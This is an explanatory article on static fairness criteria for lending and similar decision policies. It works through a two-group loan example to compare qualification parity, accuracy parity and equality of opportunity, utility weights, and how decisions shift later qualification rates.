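# Static fairness criteria for decision policies: qualification parity, accuracy parity and equality of opportunity

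## Decision policies, groups and the gap in expected utility

A static fairness criterion is a test of whether a rule for accepting or rejecting people gives equal results across groups, usually defined by race or sex, in a single round of decisions. Banks use such rules to grant loans, courts to release defendants before trial, and schools to allocate places. One formula yields three of these criteria: qualification parity, accuracy parity and equality of opportunity. Qualification parity holds when the groups contain equal shares of qualified people. Accuracy parity holds when equal shares of each group get the correct decision, and equality of opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in every group.

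Much of the recent interest in such tests comes from bail decisions. American judges use computed risk scores to help decide whom to detain, and one of the scoring systems, COMPAS, does not take race as an input. Yet *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) recounts that in Broward County, Florida, black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were more than twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Leaving race out of a rule therefore does not make its results the same for each race, and a measure is needed to say how far apart the results are and whether that is too far.

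### A lender and its reward

In the simplest case, lending, an applicant has features X, such as income and credit history, and belongs to a group Z, which here is either 0 or 1. The lender's decision A is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The label relevant to the decision, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Applicants with Y = 1 are qualified, and their share of a group is the group's qualification rate, q.

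The lender cannot see Y when it decides. At best, it knows the probability of repayment among people with the same features and group, α(x, z) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z). A decision policy maps an applicant's features and group to a probability of acceptance, π(x, z) = P(A = 1 | X = x, Z = z). A value of 0.4 means that the lender accepts four in ten such applicants at random. The theory allows randomized policies like this, but the lender in the example below uses only the values 0 and 1.

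Although the policy includes Z, the lender may not be allowed to use it. Morgenstern and Roth note in *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (2021) that explicit use of group membership is illegal in many settings, including lending and insurance. Even where such use is banned, a system can roughly reconstruct the group from other features that correlate closely enough with it, as Wilms and Heitz point out in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026).

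The lender is in this for the money. Its reward from one applicant is

R = A(Y − c),

where c is the cost of accepting someone. Take c = 0.8. The lender hands over 0.8 and gets 1 back if the applicant repays, or nothing if the applicant defaults. So a repaid loan earns 0.2, a default loses 0.8, and a refusal brings in 0 whatever the applicant would have done. The numbers are lopsided for an ordinary reason, which Liu, Dean and colleagues give in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018): a bank loses the amount of the loan on a default but makes only the interest on a repayment.

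Accepting someone who repays with chance α brings an expected reward of α(1 − c) − (1 − α)c, which simplifies to α − c. A lender that cares only about expected reward therefore accepts when α is above c and refuses when α is below it. At α = c it breaks even and can do either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved the same result for bail, where accepting becomes detaining, Y = 1 marks a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detention. The cut-off is the same for everyone, so group membership affects this lender's decision only if it changes α.

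The cut-off depends on the loss from a wrong acceptance relative to the gain from a correct one. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, the decision-maker gains 1 from a correct acceptance and loses 0.5 from a wrong one, so the break-even chance is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. With a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.8, it rises to 0.8.

### What "static" assumes

Liu and colleagues describe the usual way of studying fairness as working from a snapshot of the population. The lender decides once about each applicant, and no one reapplies. The make-up of each group is set outside the model. Morgenstern and Roth, for example, begin their analysis by taking the distribution of the data as given and studying only the decision rule.

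A less obvious assumption is that the current decision does not change the label. An applicant who would repay has Y = 1 whether or not the lender approves the loan, so a refused applicant can still count as qualified. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), a survey by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, also covers only single decisions that do not affect outcomes. In practice, a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the counts in the example below use information that no real lender has.

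Real lending is dynamic. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a borrower's credit score rises after a repayment and falls after a default, so over repeated rounds the lender's decisions change who is qualified. Static evaluation persists partly because people have to choose a policy before they can observe its effects. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) observe in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* that researchers still commonly weigh performance against fairness on a historical, static dataset, although each policy is later applied to a population it has helped to shape. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), they follow applicants over many rounds but still keep the label fixed within each round. Today's decision changes a person's features tomorrow, and it affects tomorrow's label only through those features.

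### Two groups of a thousand applicants

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and the lender sorts them into three credit bands. In both groups, applicants repay with probability 0.9 in the high band, 0.6 in the middle band and 0.2 in the low band. The groups differ only in how many applicants are in each band. Group 1 has 500 in the high band, 300 in the middle and 200 in the low, while group 0 has 200, 300 and 500 respectively.

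The example's numbers are invented, but real data show the same pattern. In the American credit-score data that Valdrighi and colleagues use for their lending experiments, white applicants are spread almost evenly over ten score classes, while nearly half of Black applicants fall into the lowest two. Black applicants in those data also repay slightly less often than white applicants with the same score, perhaps because of social circumstances that the score does not fully capture. The example leaves out this difference. It follows Liu and colleagues, who assume that the score contains all the relevant information about repayment, so a lender who knows an applicant's score learns nothing more from the applicant's group.

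With c = 0.8, the expected reward of a loan is 0.1 in the high band, −0.2 in the middle band and −0.6 in the low band. The lender therefore accepts everyone in the high band and refuses everyone else, as it would for any c between 0.6 and 0.9. Its expected reward is 50 from group 1 and 20 from group 0.

The band sizes and repayment chances give the expected number of people in each position, which is treated here as exact. In group 1 the lender accepts 500 people, of whom 450 repay and 50 default. It refuses another 500, of whom 220 would have repaid (180 from the middle band and 40 from the low band).

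| Group 1 | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 450 | 220 | 670 |
| Unqualified | 50 | 280 | 330 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In group 0 the lender accepts 200 people, of whom 180 repay. Among the 800 it refuses, 180 from the middle band and 100 from the low band would have repaid.

| Group 0 | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 280 | 460 |
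| Unqualified | 20 | 520 | 540 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the lender accepts. In these tables, it is 450 out of 670 (0.672) in group 1 and 180 out of 460 (0.391) in group 0. The true negative rate is the share of unqualified people whom the lender rejects, which is 280 out of 330 (0.848) in group 1 and 520 out of 540 (0.963) in group 0.

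### From counts to a gap

The reward R measures the lender's outcome. A fairness test needs a separate number for each applicant, usually called utility, U(Y, A), which assigns a value to each of the four combinations of label and decision. The terminology is confusing because several authors also call the lender's reward "utility". Corbett-Davies and colleagues call it "immediate utility". In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) apply the same expression to loans, call it utility, and use "benefit" for the quantity they compare between groups.

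The lender's reward R and the applicants' utility U are different functions, and an increase in one need not increase the other. Wilms and Heitz use separate tables of four values for the bank and the applicants. They require the bank's values to favour correct decisions, as R does whenever c lies between 0 and 1, but put no such condition on the applicants' values. The 520 unqualified people whom the lender rejects in group 0 add nothing to its reward, but if U is 1 for every correct decision and 0 for every wrong one, they account for most of their group's total utility.

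Valdrighi and colleagues set out the comparison between groups as follows. The expected utility of group i is

μⁱ = E[U(Y, A) | Cⁱ],

where the conditioning event Cⁱ picks out the members of group i who enter the average. It can be the whole group, written Z = i, or some part of it. The disparity is the difference between the two averages,

Δ = μ¹ − μ⁰,

and a policy counts as fair if |Δ| ≤ ω, where ω is a small tolerance. A positive Δ means that group 1 has the higher average. The test drops the sign, so a gap in favour of either group counts equally.

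To compute μⁱ from a table of counts, we take the people who satisfy Cⁱ, multiply the number in each cell by that cell's value of U, add the products, and divide by the total number of these people. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the easiest case. Here U = A, so an accepted applicant scores 1 and a rejected one 0, and Cⁱ is the whole group, so μⁱ is the group's acceptance rate. The lender accepts 0.50 of group 1 and 0.20 of group 0, so Δ = 0.30. Demographic parity ignores who would repay, so a lender can compute it without any labels. Valdrighi and colleagues leave it out of their study because they focus on labels that the decision-maker cannot see.

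Other choices of U and Cⁱ give the three criteria that do involve the label:

- For qualification parity, U = Y and Cⁱ is the whole group, so μⁱ is the qualification rate.
- For accuracy parity, U is 1 when Y = A and 0 otherwise, and Cⁱ is again the whole group. The average is then the share of correct decisions.
- For equality of opportunity, U = A and Cⁱ contains only the qualified members of the group (Y = 1 and Z = i), which makes μⁱ the true positive rate.

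One line of the original paper gives the condition for equality of opportunity as A = 1, although the paper's definition uses Y = 1. This must be a slip, because everyone with A = 1 has been accepted, so the acceptance rate among them is 1 in every group and the gap would always be zero.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) distinguishes group criteria by what should be equal and for whom. Choosing U and C is a moral choice about both.

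The tolerance ω is also a choice. Valdrighi and colleagues set it at 0.05 in their experiments, which allows a gap of five percentage points when U runs from 0 to 1, as it does in all the cases above. How strict a given ω is depends on the scale of U, because doubling every utility doubles Δ. The number of people in each group does not by itself affect the gap. If group 0 had 100 applicants in the same proportions, all its averages would stay the same.

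With more than two groups, Valdrighi and colleagues define Δ as the largest group mean minus the smallest. Their groups can combine several attributes, for example Black men, white men, Black women and white women. The means in between don't affect Δ. Four groups with means of 0.73, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 have a gap of 0.03, and so do four groups at 0.73, 0.73, 0.70 and 0.70. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, describe an alternative that adds up the differences between all pairs of groups. Counting each pair once, it gives 0.10 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. They also consider dropping the comparison and looking only at how well the worst-off group does.

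For the lender's two groups the simple difference is enough. Its policy produces these gaps:

| Criterion | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification parity | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy parity | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Equality of opportunity | 0.672 | 0.391 | 0.28 |

At a tolerance of 0.05, the policy passes the test for accuracy parity and fails the other two.

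## Choosing whose benefit counts and who is compared

The gaps of 0.21, 0.03 and 0.28 all come from the same 2,000 decisions. The rows of the table differ only in how a benefit is defined and who is included in the average. Both choices have a general form that also covers many other criteria.

### Four weights

Write w_dy for the utility of a person with decision d and label y. An accepted applicant gets w11 if qualified and w10 if not, and a rejected applicant gets w01 if qualified and w00 if not. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, describe the applicants' side of a decision with these four numbers. A single expression covers all four cases:

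U = w00 + (w10 − w00)A + (w01 − w00)Y + (w11 − w10 − w01 + w00)AY.

For an accepted but unqualified applicant (A = 1, Y = 0), the last two terms vanish and w10 is left. For an accepted and qualified one, everything cancels except w11. Since A and Y are always 0 or 1, their averages are probabilities, so the average over everyone in a group is

E[U] = w00 + (w10 − w00)P(A = 1) + (w01 − w00)P(Y = 1) + (w11 − w10 − w01 + w00)P(A = 1, Y = 1),

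where each probability is for that group alone.

Whatever the weights, then, a group's average depends on only three shares: the people the lender accepts, the people who are qualified, and the people who are both. In group 1 these are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.45, and in group 0 they are 0.20, 0.46 and 0.18. The constant w00 is the same for both groups and drops out of the difference, which leaves

Δ = 0.30(w10 − w00) + 0.21(w01 − w00) + 0.27(w11 − w10 − w01 + w00).

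Three of the criteria are now a matter of filling in numbers.

| Criterion | w11 | w10 | w01 | w00 | What remains of E[U] | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | P(A = 1) | 0.30 |
| Qualification parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | P(Y = 1) | 0.21 |
| Accuracy parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − P(A = 1) − P(Y = 1) + 2P(A = 1, Y = 1) | 0.03 |

The small gap in accuracy is the sum −0.30 − 0.21 + 0.54, so it comes from large differences that nearly cancel.

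The weights don't have to be 0 or 1. *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2023) includes a lending example in which a borrower gets 2 for a loan that is repaid, −1 for a default and 0 for a refusal. With those weights, our lender's gap is −0.30 + 3 × 0.27 = 0.51. Utility now ranges from −1 to 2, so the gap is 17% of the range and can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.30.

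### Who has a claim

No choice of weights in the whole-group formula yields equality of opportunity. The true positive rate is a ratio, P(A = 1, Y = 1) divided by P(Y = 1), and the formula only adds. To get it, we have to leave the unqualified out of the average. Among people with Y = 1,

E[U | Y = 1] = w01 + (w11 − w01)P(A = 1 | Y = 1),

and w11 = 1 with w01 = 0 gives the true positive rate. (Baumann and colleagues at one point print w01 = 1. With that value, a rejected qualified person would do as well as an accepted one, and no gap could ever appear.) The weights w10 and w00 have disappeared, so any harm that a default does to the borrower has disappeared too.

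Baumann and colleagues interpret the conditioning event as a moral statement. They call the feature that defines it the *claim differentiator*. People with the same value of this feature have the same moral claim to the benefit, but claims may differ across values because of need, merit or desert. Demographic parity has no claim differentiator, so it treats everyone's claim as equal. Equality of opportunity uses the label Y as the claim differentiator and considers only people with Y = 1.

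Baumann and colleagues also describe what a bank assumes if it adopts equality of opportunity for men and women. It assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone, and that only people who would repay have a claim, so it can ignore what happens to the rest. It also assumes that equal acceptance rates are worth having even if both men and women end up worse off. They think all of these assumptions are open to dispute. For instance, a loan might benefit someone who cannot repay it.

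If we hold the benefit fixed at acceptance (U = A) and change only who is included in the average, we can see how much the fairness criterion depends on the conditioning event.

| Who enters the average | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.30 | Demographic parity |
| The qualified | 0.672 | 0.391 | 0.28 | Equality of opportunity |
| The unqualified | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.11 | False positive rate parity |
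| Applicants in the high credit band | 1 | 1 | 0 | Conditional demographic parity |
| The accepted | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

Equalized odds requires no gap between groups among either qualified or unqualified people. Conditional demographic parity compares people who share a feature society regards as a legitimate ground for the decision. Our lender treats the groups identically within every credit band, so if an applicant's claim to a loan depends only on their band, the policy is perfectly fair. An objector would say that the unfairness lies in the groups' unequal spread across the bands, and calculating the gaps cannot show which view is right.

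As we saw, the last row can never show a gap, but the same event gives a criterion that can if the benefit is the label (U = Y). The average is then the share of accepted people who turn out to be qualified, and *predictive parity* requires this share to be equal across groups. Our lender satisfies it exactly, since 450 of 500 borrowers repay in group 1 and 180 of 200 in group 0, both 90%.

The example also shows that looking only at borrowers can mislead. Qualification, accuracy and acceptance are all equal across the groups among borrowers, but not among all applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a zero gap among accepted people does not imply a zero gap in the population, for any of their three criteria.

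Acceptance is an odd basis for a moral claim, because the decision-maker itself grants it. Basing the claim on the decision makes more sense in insurance, where the decision is the premium and the customer has paid it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes an argument, written with Michele Loi, that people who pay the same premium should on average get the same expected benefit, whatever their group. If men and women both pay $800 a year but the men's expected payouts are twice the women's, the men get twice the expected benefit for the same price.

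### Which changes of weight matter

We can check these criteria for exact parity without putting exact numbers on people's welfare. If we add a constant s to every weight and multiply every weight by t, the gap changes from Δ to tΔ. If t is not zero, the new gap is zero exactly when the old one was.

Baumann and colleagues use this to show which weights lead to which criterion. For demographic parity, everyone enters the average, w11 must equal w10, w01 must equal w00, and the two values must differ. The criteria that leave people out ask for less:

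- Equality of opportunity needs only w11 ≠ w01, among the qualified.
- False positive rate parity needs w10 ≠ w00, among the unqualified.
- Predictive parity needs w11 ≠ w10, among the accepted.

The same algebra gives two criteria that are not on their list. Qualification parity follows if w11 = w01 and w10 = w00, and accuracy parity follows if w11 = w00 and w10 = w01. In each case, the two values must again differ.

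All this assumes the weights are the same for both groups. Baumann and colleagues point to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. If a loan benefited group 0 half as much as it benefited group 1, equal utility would require twice the acceptance rate in group 0, so demographic parity would no longer be the right test.

The size of a gap, and so the meaning of the tolerance ω, still depends on the scale of U. Under equality of opportunity, the gap in utility is the gap in true positive rates multiplied by the difference between w11 and w01. If acceptance is worth 5 to a qualified applicant instead of 1, our lender's gap grows from 0.28 to 1.4.

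The multiplier t can also be negative, which turns every benefit into a harm without changing whether exact parity holds. For example, a bank that approves loans at equal rates across groups satisfies demographic parity whether the loans help borrowers or ruin them.

### A drug that harms some of its patients

Baumann and colleagues discuss a medical case where this matters. A new drug cures cancer, but in some patients it causes side effects that need another expensive treatment and badly reduce their quality of life for a year. Here A = 1 means the hospital treats a patient, and Y = 1 means the patient would have no side effects.

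They measure utility in disability-adjusted life years, where −1 is the loss of a year of full health. A patient cured without side effects gets 0, and one cured with side effects gets −0.8. An untreated patient lives with the cancer for the year and gets −0.4, whatever the drug would have done.

To limit costs, the hospital treats only patients whose chance p of avoiding side effects is above one half. Clinical trials have represented the minority group poorly, and its members are much more likely to suffer side effects. The hospital therefore treats a smaller share of them than of the majority.

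Demographic parity looks like the natural remedy. A risk of side effects does not make anyone less deserving of a cure, so there is no claim differentiator, and equal claims seem to call for equal treatment rates. But with these weights a group's average is

E[U] = −0.4 − 0.4P(A = 1) + 0.8P(A = 1, Y = 1),

and treating more people raises it only if more than half of the extra patients avoid side effects. For a single patient, treatment brings −0.8(1 − p) on average, which beats −0.4 only when p is above one half. The hospital already treats all of those patients. To raise the minority's rate it has to go below the cut-off, to someone with p = 0.3, say, whose expected utility falls from −0.40 to −0.56. If it also lowers the majority's rate, a patient with p = 0.7 goes from −0.24 to −0.40. The treatment rates converge and both groups are worse off.

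The example is this simple because the hospital's cut-off, which depends on cost, happens to equal the patients' cut-off, which depends on health. In general, the two can differ. If cost led the hospital to set its cut-off at 0.7, patients between 0.5 and 0.7 would miss a treatment that would benefit them, and a higher treatment rate for the minority could help that group.

Even with the right weights, equality is not a sensible goal here. The hospital's original rule already gives each group the highest average utility it can get from the drug. The minority's average is lower and cannot rise, so equalizing the two would mean making the majority worse off. Baumann and colleagues instead ask for the policy that is best for the worst-off group.

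### Small gaps in probability, large gaps in utility

In practice, rates are never exactly equal, if only because people have to estimate them. Analysts therefore settle for *ε-fairness*, which requires a measure of distance between the two groups' probabilities to be below a small number ε. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, prove that ε-fairness alone guarantees nothing about utility. If the groups differ at all in their share of correct acceptances or of correct rejections, then for any number K, however large, there are weights that make the utility gap at least K.

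The theorem depends on the weights having no limit. A utility gap is a sum of probability gaps, each multiplied by a difference between weights, so if any probability gap is not zero, a large enough weight can make the sum arbitrarily large. Fadina and Schmidt also show that if no probability gap in the sum exceeds ε and no difference between weights exceeds K, the disadvantage is at most 3εK, because the sum has three terms. A small probability gap therefore produces a disadvantage that is small relative to what is at stake, but ε does not measure how much is at stake.

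Fadina and Schmidt give a mortgage example with realistic stakes. A bank accepts 80% of applicants in each group, and 95% of those accepted repay in the standard group, compared with 90% in the protected group. They value a mortgage that ends in repayment at 310,000, one that ends in default at 160,000, and a refusal at 190,000. The shares of applicants who get a mortgage and repay it are therefore 0.76 and 0.72, and the gap of 0.04 is worth 6,000 per applicant. A statistician might accept a gap that small, since it is 4% of the difference in value between repaying and defaulting, but 6,000 is a lot of money.

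Their college admissions example gives a larger gap. A college admits 80% of each group, but 90% of admitted students in the standard group finish their degrees, compared with 70% in the protected group. If a degree is worth 170,000 and every other outcome is worth nothing, the gap is 27,200 per applicant. Admitting every applicant from the protected group would still leave a gap of 3,400. Under the original equal admission rates, a debt of 60,000 for each student who fails to finish would raise the gap to 36,800.

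However, the shares who get in and graduate are 0.72 and 0.56, and that gap of 16 percentage points is not really small. Comparing only admission rates misses it because those rates ignore graduation. Fixing this requires a different U, since a stricter ε would not help.

### Separate accounts for the two sides

Researchers gave individuals their own utility before the four weights appeared in this form. In *Fairness with Dynamics*, Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) studied decisions over many rounds, with separate rewards for the decision-maker and the individuals. In their lending example, the bank's reward is its profit minus a penalty for risk, and an applicant's reward is 1 if they are offered a loan and 0 otherwise. Demographic parity then requires the majority and the minority to have the same average individual reward, exactly or within a tolerance. Equality of opportunity applies the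 same requirement only to a subset of each group, such as its qualified members.

They also show that the choice of individual rewards affects whether a fair policy exists. If the rewards depend only on the decision, a fair policy always exists, because the decision-maker can ignore everyone's features and accept people at a single rate. If the rewards also depend on the person, there may be no fair policy. Qualification parity is the extreme case in a single round, because its weights are the same for acceptance and rejection, so no policy can change the gap.

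In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the same scheme by dividing a group's "supply" of a good by its "demand". For equality of opportunity, the demand is the number of qualified people and the supply is the number of them the lender accepts, so our lender's figure for group 1 is 450/670. The conditioning event determines the denominator, and U determines the numerator.

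Blandin and Kash also separate the individual's benefit from the decision-maker's cost. They prefer to compare the share of each group whose benefit reaches some threshold, rather than the average benefit, because a few extreme values can distort an average. In an earlier draft, *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021), they also say that a threshold separates how a decision affects people from what is good enough. For example, income might measure welfare everywhere, while the acceptable level varies from place to place.

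The two versions can favour different groups. With the weights of 2, −1 and 0, our lender's average benefit is 0.51 higher for group 1 than for group 0. But if we count any outcome no worse than a refusal as good, 95% of group 1 and 98% of group 0 have a good outcome. Group 0 has the higher rate because fewer of its members get loans, so fewer default. The gap of 0.03 is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the policy passes.

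Blandin and Kash also redefine "qualified" to mean that some available decision would be good enough for both the person and the decision-maker. In the simple lending model, this is equivalent to Y = 1. The two definitions differ when the decision itself changes the label, as when a prison sentence causes someone to reoffend.

Blandin and Kash tested the threshold version on the German Credit Dataset, a standard collection of 1,000 loan applications, by comparing how six algorithms treated men and women. The dataset sets the cost of a default at 5 and the cost of refusing a good applicant at 1. They assumed that applicants and lender share the same interests, so an applicant's benefit was the negative of the lender's cost, and they counted every outcome except default as good. They found an apparent trade-off between lower costs and fairness when they used the usual measures of demographic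 parity and equality of opportunity, but none when they used the utility measure.

Some of that agreement follows from the set-up, because defaults are both by far the most expensive outcome for the lender and the only outcome counted as bad in the fairness measure. A bank that refused every applicant would get a perfect fairness score, with 100% of both men and women avoiding default.

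## Qualification parity: equal shares of qualified people

The lender's decisions in this round cannot change its result on qualification parity, because the decision A does not appear in the qualification rate, E[Y | Z = i]. The gap would still be 0.21 if the lender accepted all 2,000 applicants, refused them all or tossed a coin for each one.

Qualification parity is useless for comparing policies within a single round, because every policy satisfies it if the groups have equal qualification rates and none does otherwise. For example, if half of each group would repay, a lender that accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0 satisfies qualification parity exactly.

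Qualification parity describes the population, so we can only use it to judge a policy by looking at the population in later rounds. When Valdrighi and colleagues trained an algorithm to keep gaps small, they therefore penalised it for the next round's gap in qualification parity, but for the current round's gap in the other criteria.

The name comes from later authors such as these, who cite *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) for the idea. Zhang and colleagues studied how the gap in qualification rates changes when a decision-maker repeatedly applies a static fairness constraint. They did not propose a test for one round of decisions.

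### How decisions change who is qualified

In the model, a lender or employer maximises its reward in each round without considering later rounds. After each decision people may work harder, copy others or give up, and four probabilities for each group summarise these reactions. T_yd is the chance that a person with label y who receives decision d will be qualified in the next round. For example, T10 is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified after a rejection. The label comes first in these subscripts, unlike in the weights w_dy, where the decision comes first.

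With TPR and TNR for a group's true positive and true negative rates, its qualification rate in the next round is

q′ = q[T11 · TPR + T10(1 − TPR)] + (1 − q)[T01(1 − TNR) + T00 · TNR].

The first bracket is the share of qualified people who stay qualified, and the second is the share of unqualified people who become qualified. The policy has an effect only through the two rates.

Zhang and colleagues focus on two regimes. In the first, which they call the "leg-up" effect, acceptance helps people qualify whatever their current label (T11 ≥ T10 and T01 ≥ T00), perhaps because it gives them better resources. In the second, which they call "lack of motivation", both inequalities point the other way because accepted people see less reason to make an effort. Mixed cases are possible, but in them a slight change in the numbers can reverse the conclusions.

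### One round with our lender

Suppose that in both groups T11 = 0.9, T10 = 0.8, T01 = 0.5 and T00 = 0.3, so acceptance gives everyone a leg up. The expected number of qualified people in group 1 after one round is

450 × 0.9 + 220 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5 + 280 × 0.3 = 690,

and the same sum for group 0 gives 552. The gap falls from 0.21 to 0.138, although the lender did nothing to reduce it.

We can rearrange the update rule to see why. The new gap is

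0.5 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.105 + 0.027 + 0.006.

The first term, the old gap multiplied by T10 − T00, would remain even if the lender refused everyone. The other two terms come from the lender's acceptances. The lender accepts more people from group 1, both qualified and unqualified, and acceptance helps them, so its decisions add 0.033 to the gap.

Suppose the lender has to satisfy equality of opportunity. It can lower group 1's true positive rate to group 0's by rejecting about 209 of the 500 high-band applicants in group 1. Each rejection lowers the expected number of qualified people in the next round by 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. The lender can instead raise group 0's rate to match group 1's by accepting about 215 of the 300 middle-band applicants in group 0. Each acceptance raises the expected number of qualified people by 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14.

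| Policy | Group 1, next round | Group 0, next round | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's own policy | 0.690 | 0.552 | 0.138 |
| Reject 209 more in group 1 | 0.667 | 0.552 | 0.115 |
| Accept 215 more in group 0 | 0.690 | 0.582 | 0.108 |
| Refuse everyone | 0.635 | 0.530 | 0.105 |
| Accept everyone | 0.768 | 0.684 | 0.084 |

The two ways of equalising leave similar gaps, but only the extra acceptances help group 0. The extra rejections are cheaper for the lender, but they leave group 0 unchanged and group 1 with 23 fewer qualified people.

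Refusing everyone produces a smaller gap than either but leaves both groups with their lowest qualification rates in the table. Accepting everyone gives the smallest gap and the highest rates, but the lender would lose 470 instead of earning 70. That row also depends on the generous assumption that T01 is higher than T00, which means that a loan improves the prospects even of people who default on it.

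### When the same constraint widens the gap

If acceptance instead reduces motivation, the numbers swap to T11 = 0.8, T10 = 0.9, T01 = 0.3 and T00 = 0.5. The lender's own policy then leaves a gap of 0.051. With the same applicants as before, equalising true positive rates now widens the gap, to 0.074 if the lender rejects more of group 1 and to 0.081 if it accepts more of group 0.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general long-run result of this kind. They assume that each policy leads to a single equilibrium, where the qualification rates stop changing, and that people with the same label have the same distribution of features in both groups, but the groups react differently to decisions. Under these assumptions, demographic parity and equality of opportunity never widen the long-run gap in the leg-up regime and never narrow it in the lack-of-motivation regime.

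Without a fairness constraint, the lender sets a stricter cut-off for the less qualified group, because its members are less likely to repay than members of the other group with the same features. Either constraint loosens that cut-off and tightens the other group's. The lender then accepts more people from the less qualified group, and whether this helps them depends on how acceptance affects them.

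The effects are different when the groups react alike but the unqualified members of one group tend to have worse features than those of the other. In the leg-up regime, if the gain from accepting a qualified person is large enough relative to the loss from accepting an unqualified one, equality of opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification rates. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or leave the other group with the lower rate. If two groups with different features would have reached equal qualification rates without any constraint, imposing either criterion makes the rates unequal.

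Sometimes no cut-off can equalise the groups. With the first set of probabilities, a group's rate would settle at 0.60 if the lender always refused and at 0.83 if it always accepted. If group 0 instead had T11 = 0.8, T10 = 0.7, T01 = 0.2 and T00 = 0.1, its range would be only 0.25 to 0.50. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the ranges do not overlap, no policy based on cut-offs can bring the two groups to the same rate. Equalising them would require changing the probabilities, for instance by training borrowers.

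So the outcome depends heavily on four numbers per group, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. They started from American credit scores and tried a range of assumed values in the leg-up regime. When Black and white borrowers reacted alike, demographic parity generally led to equal repayment rates. Equality of opportunity did so only when qualified people were likely enough to stay qualified after a rejection. When that chance was small, equality of opportunity made the inequality worse as T01 rose. In a second simulation, based on the COMPAS data, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29% of the combinations in which detention made later reoffending less likely.

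### Simulations in which the gap barely moved

Valdrighi and colleagues published more discouraging simulations in May 2026. They ran seven algorithms, most designed to reduce unfairness, in a lending model that starts with a qualification gap of 0.43. All seven averaged a gap of 0.42, including one that had access to every applicant's true label.

Most of this follows from the model's rules. As in the model of Liu and colleagues, scores rise after a repayment, fall after a default and stay the same after a refusal. Applicants in the lowest classes, where nearly half of the Black applicants start, are more likely to default than to repay, so lending to them tends to make them less qualified. In our example, by contrast, unqualified people had a 30% chance of becoming qualified after a refusal, and half of the gap disappeared without any help from the lender.

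In the bail model the gap was 0.13 or 0.14 for every algorithm, again because the decision-maker had little influence on it. The decision-maker had more influence in the school admission model, which uses data from Brazil's national exam. There, the decision-maker chooses students for a preparatory programme. Being selected or having passed before raises a student's chance of passing later exams, and getting older lowers it. The algorithms' average gaps ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, against a target of 0.05.

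Every algorithm failed that test, but the disadvantaged group became more qualified over time under all of them. Checking only whether the gap had fallen below 0.05 would miss this improvement. Because the researchers chose the dynamics, the simulations can't be used to estimate how much influence real lenders and schools have. They do show that every policy tried can fail to meet a tolerance that looks modest.

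### Equality at whose expense

The table row where the lender refuses everyone illustrates an objection to any rule based only on the gap. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, build on a "no-harm" principle from earlier work by Martinez and colleagues. A policy violates this principle if it lowers one or more groups' qualifications for the sake of equality and no other group gains. Blandin and Kash measure harm against the policy the decision-maker would choose if it cared only about its own reward.

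Their remedy is to train the decision-maker on a reward with three parts:

R = λD RD + λQ RQ + λF RF.

RD is the decision-maker's own reward, RQ is the sum of the two groups' qualifications in the next round, and RF is higher when the accumulated gap between them grows less. The user chooses the weights λ.

If λQ and λF are equal, the policy that maximises R cannot harm the disadvantaged group, because the sum of two numbers minus the gap between them is twice the smaller number. In our example, the sum minus the gap is 1.104 under the lender's own policy, 1.164 if the lender accepts more of group 0, and 1.060 if it refuses everyone. Rejecting more of group 1 also gives 1.104, but it earns the lender less, so the RD term makes R lower than under the lender's own policy.

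The protection disappears if the user puts too much weight on equality. Ignoring the lender's reward, refusing everyone scores better than the lender's own policy once λF is more than about 2.3 times λQ.

Blandin and Kash tested the idea in a two-round lending model with three possible credit scores. In one scenario, repaying a loan exhausts disadvantaged applicants' finances, so their scores fall even after they repay. They first tried a constraint adapted from equality of opportunity, which kept the average later scores of initially qualified applicants in the two groups within 0.05 of each other. The lender met this constraint by making poor decisions about the advantaged group, and both groups ended up with lower scores than without it. The overall gap did not shrink, because the constraint did not cover applicants who were initially unqualified. Policies trained on all three parts of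 the reward raised both groups' scores. The model illustrates the objection well but is too small to be more than weak evidence about actual credit markets.

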